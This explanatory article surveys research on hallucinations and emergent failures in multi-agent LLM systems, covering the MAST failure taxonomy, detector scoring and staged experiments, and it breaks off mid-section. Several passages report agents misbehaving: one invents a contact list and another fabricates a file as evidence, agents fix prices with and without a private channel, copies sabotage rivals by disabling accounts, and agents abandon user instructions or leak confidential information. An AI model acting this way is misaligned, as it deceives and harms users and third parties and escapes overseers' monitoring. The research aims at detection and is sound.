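# Detecting emergent failures and hallucinations in multi-agent LLM systems

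## What counts as a hallucination or an emergent failure when several agents work together?

A large language model (LLM) generates text by predicting how it continues, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers now give these models tools and let them work through tasks in many steps. They also combine several of these "agents" so that each works from what the others have written. For example, one agent might search for documents while another drafts a report from the results. Such a system can fail even when no single agent looks faulty, and a fact that one agent invents can become the group's conclusion. Research on detecting these failures is new, and papers still define its main terms differently.

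### Agents, topologies and traces

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with instructions and tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting through a tool and observing the outcome, after which the model plans again. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. A multi-agent system has two or more linked agents. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a file that one agent writes and another later opens. Ten copies started from one specification count as ten agents, each with its own context (the text it is working from).

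A system's topology is the pattern of which agents read each agent's output. It can be drawn as a directed graph, with arrows from each agent to its readers. In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. In an orchestrated system, one agent splits up a task, sends the parts to subagents and assembles their results. In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, often ending with a vote. Agents in a shared workspace may exchange no messages and interact only through common files, code or memory. The topology determines where errors can spread and where someone could check for them. In a chain, a mistake by the second agent can reach the end only through the agents after it, while in a shared workspace, any agent that opens a file can pick up a mistake in it.

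When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were still rare. Coding assistants that start worker agents were the main exception. Agents working for different employees could also interact by accident in a shared document or calendar.

A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' hallucinations, divides each trace into steps made up of a thought, an action and an observation, and its traces average 7.6 steps. The traces that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read closely to build a catalogue of failure types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* averaged more than 15,000 lines of text.

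### Two forms of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source does not support, even if it is true. Once models began answering questions without a source text, "hallucination" came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses and calls them faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination.

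An answer can be true and still contradict the source the model was given. For example, a model might receive a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where he lives, answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that "hallucination" means little until someone specifies the reference for truth and which source takes priority when sources conflict. They define an output as hallucinated if at least one claim in it is false according to that reference. Claims that the reference leaves open do not count, so their definition is narrower than the old summarisation usage. A definition that covers both traditions is content that is false or that the material given to the agent does not support.

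Checking whether a claim is true requires an outside reference, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, while checking whether it is supported requires only the evidence the model was meant to use. Some researchers would not call a plain factual error a hallucination. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) does not count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong only because the world has changed since training.

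The distinction between false and unsupported claims matters in practice when several agents work together, because an agent's input includes what other agents wrote. For example, agent A might read a clinic's annual report, which gives 400 patients, and note down 4,000. Agent B receives only the note and repeats the 4,000 in a press release. Both claims are false, but only A's is unsupported by the agent's input. A checker that compares each agent's output with its input will therefore flag A's note and pass B's press release, which is the text the public reads.

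*AgentHallu* offers a formal way to tell the originator from the repeater. Take a failed run $\tau$ with final answer $y(\tau)$, replace step $t$ with a correct version, and let the later steps run again from there to get a new run $\tau^{(t)}$. The steps whose correction rescues the run form the set

$$\mathcal{H}(\tau) = \{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\},$$

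where $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the right answer, and the responsible step is the earliest member of the set. Correcting B's sentence would repair the press release, and so would correcting A's note. A's step comes first, so A is the originator. The method inherits a loose notion of hallucination, though. *AgentHallu* counts any plausible run with a wrong final answer, including runs in which the agent merely left out a tool call.

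In real cases, it can also be hard to separate inventing a false claim from repeating one. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. As Reid and colleagues recount, o3 asked another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. By creating the file, the Sonnet agent both repeated a false claim and produced new evidence for it.

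### Emergent failure in three invented cases

Cemri and colleagues count any run in which the system does not achieve its intended task objectives as a failure. An emergent failure is a failure of the whole system that arises from interaction between agents and that testing each agent alone would not show. Here, testing an agent alone means giving it its instructions and sound inputs, with no other agent running, and judging the output by that agent's own assignment. The idea of emergent failure is older than language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to earlier work on accidents that arise among controllers even though every component works as designed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

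Four agents are preparing a builder's quote. The estimating agent adds €1,240 and €860 and gets €2,000, and the others copy that figure into the contract, the invoice and the covering email. By the definition, this failure is not emergent. Interaction spread the error, but it began as one agent's ordinary slip, which testing that agent on enough sums would reveal. Reid and colleagues (2026) call this a cascading reliability failure, one that begins with a single agent's error. The failure would be emergent if the other three agents had each computed €2,100 and then dropped it to agree with the estimate, because each of them would have got the sum right when working alone.

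A multi-agent system can fail because no agent passes on a fact that another needs. Suppose one agent books a hall for a lecture. The contract lists a closing time of nine, but the agent was asked for an address and a price, which it returns correctly. A second agent schedules the lecture from eight to ten, which fits everything it has received. Both agents pass their own tests, but the hall closes halfway through the lecture. *Dittany* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which agents complete their assigned work but their combined output leaves part of the request unmet. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), groups of agents reached 30.1% accuracy when the needed facts were split among them, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

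The booking agent can be faulted here, and a tester could have checked whether it volunteers closing times, but a tester would be unlikely to think of that check before learning that the scheduling agent needs the closing time. Once people understand an interaction failure, they can often imitate the other agents with a script and test one live agent against them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with four scripted informants, one of which lies. Whether a failure counts as emergent therefore depends partly on which tests people already know to run.

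**A shared resource runs out.** Eight copies of one agent share a database that accepts 100 queries a minute and locks everyone out above that. Each copy sends 20 queries, a reasonable share of the full quota, but together they send 160 and are locked out. Any copy would work if tested alone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a system-level failure of this sort as individually harmless actions that add up, through a shared environment, to an avoidable harm. The harm has to be avoidable because a resource that could never have met the need is simply scarce. In this case it was avoidable, since the copies could have sent 12 queries each and stayed under the limit.

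Agents that reason alike are more likely to overload a shared resource, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why. Suppose ten agents each try to use a resource with probability one half, and it can serve seven. If they choose independently, eight or more try to use it in 56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or 5.5% of the time. If they reason alike and all make the same choice, all ten try to use it half the time, even though average demand is five in both cases. In one run of an Anthropic experiment with a shared job queue, agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

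Testing each agent alone would thus reveal the miscalculation and miss both the closing time and the query limit.

### Failures without an error message

A failure can be silent whether or not it is emergent. A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without an error message or crash. The builder's wrong quote is silent, but the overloaded database is not, because it returns errors. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes that conventional software usually reports its faults with explicit error codes, whereas agent systems can depart from the intended behaviour without any clear signal. In the runs of *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent.

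An explicit error can go unnoticed when a language model takes it as input. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents a working system in which a logging bug saved a web error page among the data for a news digest. The model downstream wrote a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it to the user. The paper calls such behaviour "fail-plausible".

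### What an observer can see and ask

How much of this an observer can detect depends on what they have access to. Some see only the final output, while others can read the messages between agents or the full trace, which adds tool calls, tool results and any intermediate reasoning the system recorded. In the lecture example, the final programme looks fine. The messages show that no agent mentioned a closing time, but only the trace shows that the booking agent had received one. Limited access can hide even crude faults. *MAESTRO* reports that LLM judges (language models used to grade other systems) struggled to recognise crashes and timeouts when given only the final response and the correct answer.

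The deepest level is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Reading them requires access to the model itself. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) record them just before each action, giving 4,096 numbers per step for one small Llama model. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on, and activations can be examined without relying on that reasoning.

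At any level of access to a run, an observer can ask whether it failed, what kind of failure it was, and where the failure began. People find each question harder than the one before. The annotators of *AgentHallu* had the correct answers, and before discussing their disagreements they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, 81.9% on its category, and 77.9% on the step responsible. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) argues that researchers must understand the kinds of failure before they can detect or trace them.

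*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the decisive step that introduced the failure in a failed trace. By the replacement test above, that is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the run into a success. In the lecture example, it is the booking agent's reply, even though the reply followed the instructions exactly, so a decisive step is not always a mistake. The database example has no decisive step, because if one copy had sent nothing, the other seven would still have sent 140 queries. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and attribute the outcome to the participating agents only as a group. Naagarajan and Streif find a similar case when an agent gives up while the goal is still within reach. No step ruined the run, so by convention they label the point where the agent gave up.

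### How to score a detector

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs, of which 50 fail. It flags 40 of the failures and 95 of the 950 good runs. Its recall, the share of failures it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good runs it flags, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that failed, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If 500 of the 1,000 runs had failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. Precision therefore depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor. It stays low when failures are rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

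Most monitors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold for an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank failures above successes, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

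A monitor's AUROC can be low even when its recall and precision are high. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, 596 of 660 runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have had 100% recall and 90% precision. An LLM judge they tried labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its AUROC was 0.433.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 runs as failed, and they agree on 90 runs. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 82% of runs, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than accuracy. When Cemri and colleagues checked an LLM judge's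 failure labels against those of human experts, its accuracy was 0.89 but its kappa was only 0.58. Adding a few worked examples to the judge's prompt raised accuracy to 0.94 and kappa to 0.77.

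## What kinds of failure have been found, and how common are they?

Many researchers describe failures in multi-agent systems with a list of 14 types called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025 with a large set of labelled traces. Other groups have since applied its labels to newer models, and some have written their own lists for settings that MAST does not cover.

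### How MAST came about

Six experts read 150 traces of agents writing programs or solving maths problems in five frameworks (software packages for building and running multi-agent systems). They started without preset categories, noted whatever went wrong, compared their notes across traces, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure. This approach, which social scientists call grounded theory, took each expert more than 20 hours.

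Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the labels the same way. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or removed types. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.88 in the final rounds, but this was on at most 15 traces and after about ten hours of discussion. Human labellers reached 0.79 on traces from two frameworks not used to develop the list, which is probably a better guide to how the labels work on new material.

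### The 14 types

Cemri and colleagues applied the finished list to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

| Group | Type | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
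| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier point in the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
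| | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has contributed | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something others need | 0.85% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but is inadequate | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
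| | Premature termination | Work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the labels, not runs. Because a run can carry several labels, step repetition may well occur in far more than 15.7% of runs. Three of the frameworks (AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT) supplied 83% of the traces, so the shares mostly describe those three.

The four most common types account for just over half of the labels. In one case of step repetition, a planning agent working on a bug in a plotting library produced the same paragraph of reasoning twice. In a case of reasoning–action mismatch, an agent worked out how to fix a bug but told the planning agent only where the relevant code was. In a third case, two agents were working on a maths problem that lacked the necessary numbers. One pointed this out, but the other kept telling it to continue. In a case of disobeying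 the specification, ChatDev was asked for a word game without a fixed word list but wrote one with a fixed list.

Only two of the failures in MAST, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. A single agent can make other errors on the list, such as repeating steps or stopping too early. Interaction between agents may still cause these errors in a particular run, but much of what MAST lists as going wrong in multi-agent systems is not emergent failure.

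### A missing username format

Information withholding is the rarest type of failure, but it has one of the clearest examples. The AppWorld framework imitates everyday services such as e-mail and a music player. A supervisor agent holds the user's login details, and each service has its own agent that can read its documentation. In one trace, the phone service's agent did not tell the supervisor what format the username had to take, and the supervisor did not ask, so logins failed repeatedly and the task failed.

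Either agent could have prevented this with a single sentence. Cemri and colleagues label the trace as information withholding, but the supervisor's silence also fits failure to ask for clarification. They note that information may be missing because one agent withheld it, or because another ignored it or lost it from its history. Choosing the right label requires the full trace, to establish which agent had the information and what happened to it next.

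### How reliable the labels are

Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the 1,642 traces because reading them by hand would have taken too long. They gave OpenAI's o1 model each trace, the definitions and some worked examples. As the previous section described, adding examples improved the judge's agreement with human experts. With them, its recall was 0.77 and its precision 0.83, so it missed almost a quarter of the labels the experts had assigned, and about one in six of its own labels was wrong. Its accuracy was higher, at 0.94, because most failure types are absent from most traces and accuracy also counts every type the judge correctly leaves out.

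In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), independent raters did not reproduce a model judge's explanations of why individual answers had failed, which is a reason for caution about such labels in general. Low agreement between a judge and a human can mean that the category is vague, and checking this requires a second human rater. MAST's labels do have agreement between humans, though it was measured on only a few traces. The 2026 paper also notes that two raters can disagree about individual items and still produce similar overall rates, so the shares in the table may be more reliable than the label on any one trace.

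### Failure rates, old and new

The frameworks that Cemri and colleagues tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The frameworks ran on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Some of the tasks were deliberately easy, such as programming tic-tac-toe. But the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates are best treated as a record of how older systems performed.

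Measurements from 2026 use different tasks, so they do not directly show how far the older rates have fallen. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent diagnosing faults in IT systems. Mean recall was 75.5% with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 types of failure with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent never lost conversation history with Gemini-3-Flash, but it did in 24% of the GPT-OSS-120B traces.

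Much smaller models still have coordination failures in most conversations. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the original MAST judge prompt, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, on conversations between models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Coordination failures appeared in 67.8% of conversations before the paper's proposed training and 62.0% after it.

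Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, tested seven newer models on a game in which three agents defuse a simulated bomb. One sees the bomb but cannot hear, another has the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut wires but cannot see. Teams failed in about half of the 1,512 episodes. The failure rate was 14% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 80% for Qwen-3.8-Flash, although Qwen ran with its extended reasoning turned off. Its failure rate fell to about 40% when reasoning was on and uncapped. The study did not include the most capable models available, which may fail less than 14% of the time.

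### Errors in runs that succeed

A common type of failure may be a poor warning sign. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which also applied MAST to the three models that Sebin and colleagues tested, step repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent tracing a fault often has good reason to run the same query twice, for instance to see whether a service has recovered. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap is built in, however, because if an agent checks its answer and the answer is wrong, the check was almost by definition inadequate.

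Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar pattern in debates between agents running open-weight models. They built their own list of failures from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, then examined 500 that ended in a right one. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. The successful debates differed mostly in that the agents recovered from their mistakes. A detector that raised an alarm at every error would therefore flag nearly all the successful debates too.

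### System design or model ability?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how a system is organised, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. They compare these systems to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are skilled.

They tested the idea on ChatDev, which imitates a software company. Its chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agent had agreed. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could close a discussion, and they told the testing agent to look for edge cases. With GPT-4o unchanged, success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, the gain of 9.4 percentage points that the paper highlights. When they instead changed the workflow to repeat until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with every review, success reached 40.6%. With only 32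 tasks, these figures correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the new workflow.

A second experiment used 200 maths problems, with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but dividing the work among three specialised agents raised it only to 85.5%, a gain that could be chance. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by more than four points. How much a redesign helps therefore depends on the model.

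The MAST shares are weak evidence for the design view. Cemri and colleagues chose to focus on failures that better design might reduce, and they grouped failures under "system design" without measuring what caused them. They acknowledge that an agent may disobey a specification because of the system's design, a poor prompt or the model's limits.

Other researchers attach more importance to the model's abilities. *CooperBench* (2026) examined failed collaborations between coding agents running five models and traced them to gaps in the agents' ability to share key information, keep their commitments and anticipate what their partners were doing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that the advantage of multi-agent systems over single agents shrinks as models improve. Developers may therefore have less need for teams, though this finding doesn't show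 that better models make teams reliable.

Results from the bomb game support both views. Under the same rules and roles, communication problems caused about 75% of losses for the two weakest models and 30% for the strongest, so better models avoided many of these problems. But GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when it worked alone with all the information, and 41% as a team of three. Since the model was the same, dividing up the information and restricting communication lowered its success rate by 49 percentage points.

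Studies of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems suggest that design plays a larger role in failures. Kim (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, found that the most common failures persisted across all the models tested. Richer messages between agents cut communication-related failures by up to 15 percentage points, while changes to prompts alone did not solve the main problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as evidence that an architectural failure can persist even with a more capable model, but adds that better messages cannot help an agent that misreads accurate data.

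In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% across frameworks, while switching one of the best frameworks from Qwen to Claude Sonnet added 10.8 points. These figures somewhat overstate the importance of design relative to the model, because they cover many frameworks but only one change of model. The effect of design also depends on what is changed. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two question-answering benchmarks, but assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect and going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

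To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run several frameworks with several models on the same tasks and count each type of failure. A type that becomes less common with better models in every framework is mainly a problem of model ability, while one that persists until the framework changes is mainly a problem of design. Cemri and colleagues report a small version of this experiment in their appendix, using two older open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B. The table gives the number of traces out of 100 in which the judge found each type.

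| Type | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

Task derailment depended mainly on the model. Failing to stop became rare only when the better model ran in MetaGPT, whereas either change alone was enough for reasoning–action mismatch. This suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on the type of failure. None of the 2026 studies above repeats this comparison for each type across several frameworks and current frontier models.

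### What MAST leaves out

Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents whose estimates converged on a midpoint, a failure that did not fit any one MAST type. The paper also aims to predict a system's failures from its design, whereas MAST describes failures after they happen.

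MAST's traces come from agents that work towards a shared goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations and cannot see one another's files. The researchers derived 20 types of failure from more than 2,500 runs on models including Opus-5 and GPT-5.6. Some agents reported that documents were "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. The researchers found no trace in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They relied heavily on automated tagging and made no claims about how common each type is.

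They also found failures in runs that appeared successful. In one negotiation, two agents filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage. *When Errors Become Narratives* points out that MAST comes from benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong or unfinished result. The incidents the paper describes came from systems in daily use. They caused no visible task failure, and people discovered them hours to months later.

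MAST has no failure type for hallucination, which is its most important omission for anyone trying to catch invented facts. Cemri and colleagues regard hallucination as a limitation of the underlying model. In the builder's quote from the previous section, MAST has a label for the agents' failure to check the total, but none for the wrong total itself.

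## Which failures appear only when agents interact, and how are they provoked in tests?

Cemri and colleagues built MAST from traces of agents doing ordinary tasks. Such traces show what went wrong, but rarely show whether the failure needed more than one agent. To find out, researchers place several agents in a staged situation and vary one condition, such as the agents' goals, their number, whether they can exchange messages, or whether one source lies. They then compare the group's result with that of a single agent doing the same job, or with the best possible result.

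### What to compare a group with

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, use tasks simple enough to have a known best result, such as sharing out software jobs or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. Each combination of choices $x$ earns the group a total reward $F(x)$. If $x^*$ is the best combination, the group's regret is

$$R(x) = F(x^*) - F(x).$$

A regret of zero means the group could not have done better. An auditor can run the task with and without some condition, such as a private channel, and see whether regret rises.

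Most real tasks have no known optimum, so researchers more often compare the group with a single agent or with independent agents, which can mislead. In an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while independent agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the folders the independent agents had to search. Within those folders, the group and the independent agents found roughly as many flaws for the same amount of text.

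### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and start from similar instructions tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. When Anthropic set 30 agents to work on building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

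These choices are harmless when one agent makes them but cause trouble when agents share a limited resource, as in the overloaded job queue described earlier. Those agents had no other way to coordinate, and they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this tendency with 50 copies of a small GPT model that chose between two roads each day. If $n$ agents took a road, the trip lasted $20 + 80n/50$ minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents then took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a split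 of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road travelled for 95.2 minutes but would have needed only 26.4 if it alone had switched. None of the ten groups got out of this crowding within 100 rounds.

Staying put makes sense for a driver who expects everyone else to switch, but it fails when everyone reasons the same way. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents but did not lock onto one road. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when only five agents got the warning and the others saw the previous day's travel times, 71 minutes when no agent got the warning, and 95 minutes when all did.

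Agents can overload one resource even when their information is accurate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. At the last decision in one test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could take six and the other two. The agents saw correct evidence of the recovery, but in all 24 of these runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, they sent all nine jobs to the recovered server, so six finished when eight could have.

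The researchers then gave each agent a number, with no instruction on how to use it. With two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups of agents finished more jobs when their numbers differed than when they were the same. Across all runs, agents picked each server about as often as before, but fewer of them picked the same one at the same moment. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown this difference.

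### Collusion with and without a private channel

Acting alike can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. In Bertrand competition, a standard economic model, sellers of identical goods set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, which should push the price down to cost. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such a market, with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

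A monitor that reads messages would not detect the second case, because there were no messages to read. But matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to the same price. How far the price stayed above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic's report does not include that figure.

Nakamura and colleagues scored actions and messages separately. They gave two agents in a cooperative team a secret channel but no instruction to misuse it. To see whether the pair gained at the others' expense, the researchers calculated how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if this amount was smaller, on average, for its members than for the other agents. Adding the channel increased this advantage in 11 of 19 models, but an LLM judge's suspicion of the messages rose by a full point on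 its five-point scale in only two.

An increase in the advantage in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of collusion, since random variation would raise it in about half of them. The secret channel also gave the pair more capacity to communicate, and the experiment cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

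Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Reading messages can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses, which is one reason other researchers look for collusion in activations.

### When to believe another agent

In Anthropic's test with a lying informant, mentioned earlier, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic did not warn the agent about unreliable sources, but the agent could identify the liar because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the agent's decisions with those of two fixed policies. One trusted every report, and the other ignored the liar once its reports had contradicted those of two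 other scouts. At higher rates of lying, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but fell to 62% for models in its smaller Sonnet line.

Agents can make the opposite mistake when they should believe one member over the rest. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile". *Consilience* (2026) defines this as a setup in which the facts that all members share favour a plausible but inferior option, while facts known to only one member each reveal the better option if the group pools them. Human groups often fail because they keep returning to what everyone already knows. Li and colleagues adapted the test for language models in the study described earlier, in which groups did far worse than one agent with all the facts.

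Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. Deciding each episode by a single coin toss would have been right half the time, so most of the models did worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The shared facts misled the groups, and discussion usually failed to correct the error.

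More scepticism would reduce errors in the scout experiment but increase them in the hidden profile. Suppose the facts a group shares favour option A by two points, and one member reports a private fact that favours option B by five. If the others accept the report in full, B wins. If they give it a third of its weight, it adds about 1.7 points to B, and A wins. Discounting the report helps if it is a lie but causes an error if it is true, and the message may look the same in both cases.

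Listeners need a way to tell the two cases apart. In the scout experiment they can compare overlapping reports, but in a hidden profile only the speaker holds the decisive fact, so they have to check it at its source or rely on the speaker's past record. Anthropic points out that people have reputations, courts and peer review for this, while agents have no equivalent yet. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that it was better at judging particular reports rather than just more trusting or more suspicious.

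### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also staged a conflict between three copies of one model. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The task would have been ordinary for one agent working alone, but the copies soon mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals, for instance by disabling their accounts or shutting down their programs.

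Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified how each ended. It counted an ending as "force" if an agent locked out the others, "passivity" if all but one gave up, and "truce" if all agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most with Opus 4.8 settled within two hours.

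The high truce rate does not capture sabotage that agents later reversed. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent first won by force and then undid what it had done, which an auditor who looked only at the ending would miss. A truce also did not always give users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions, though no user had agreed to this.

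### Problems that no agent takes on

Teams can neglect a goal even when all their members share it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

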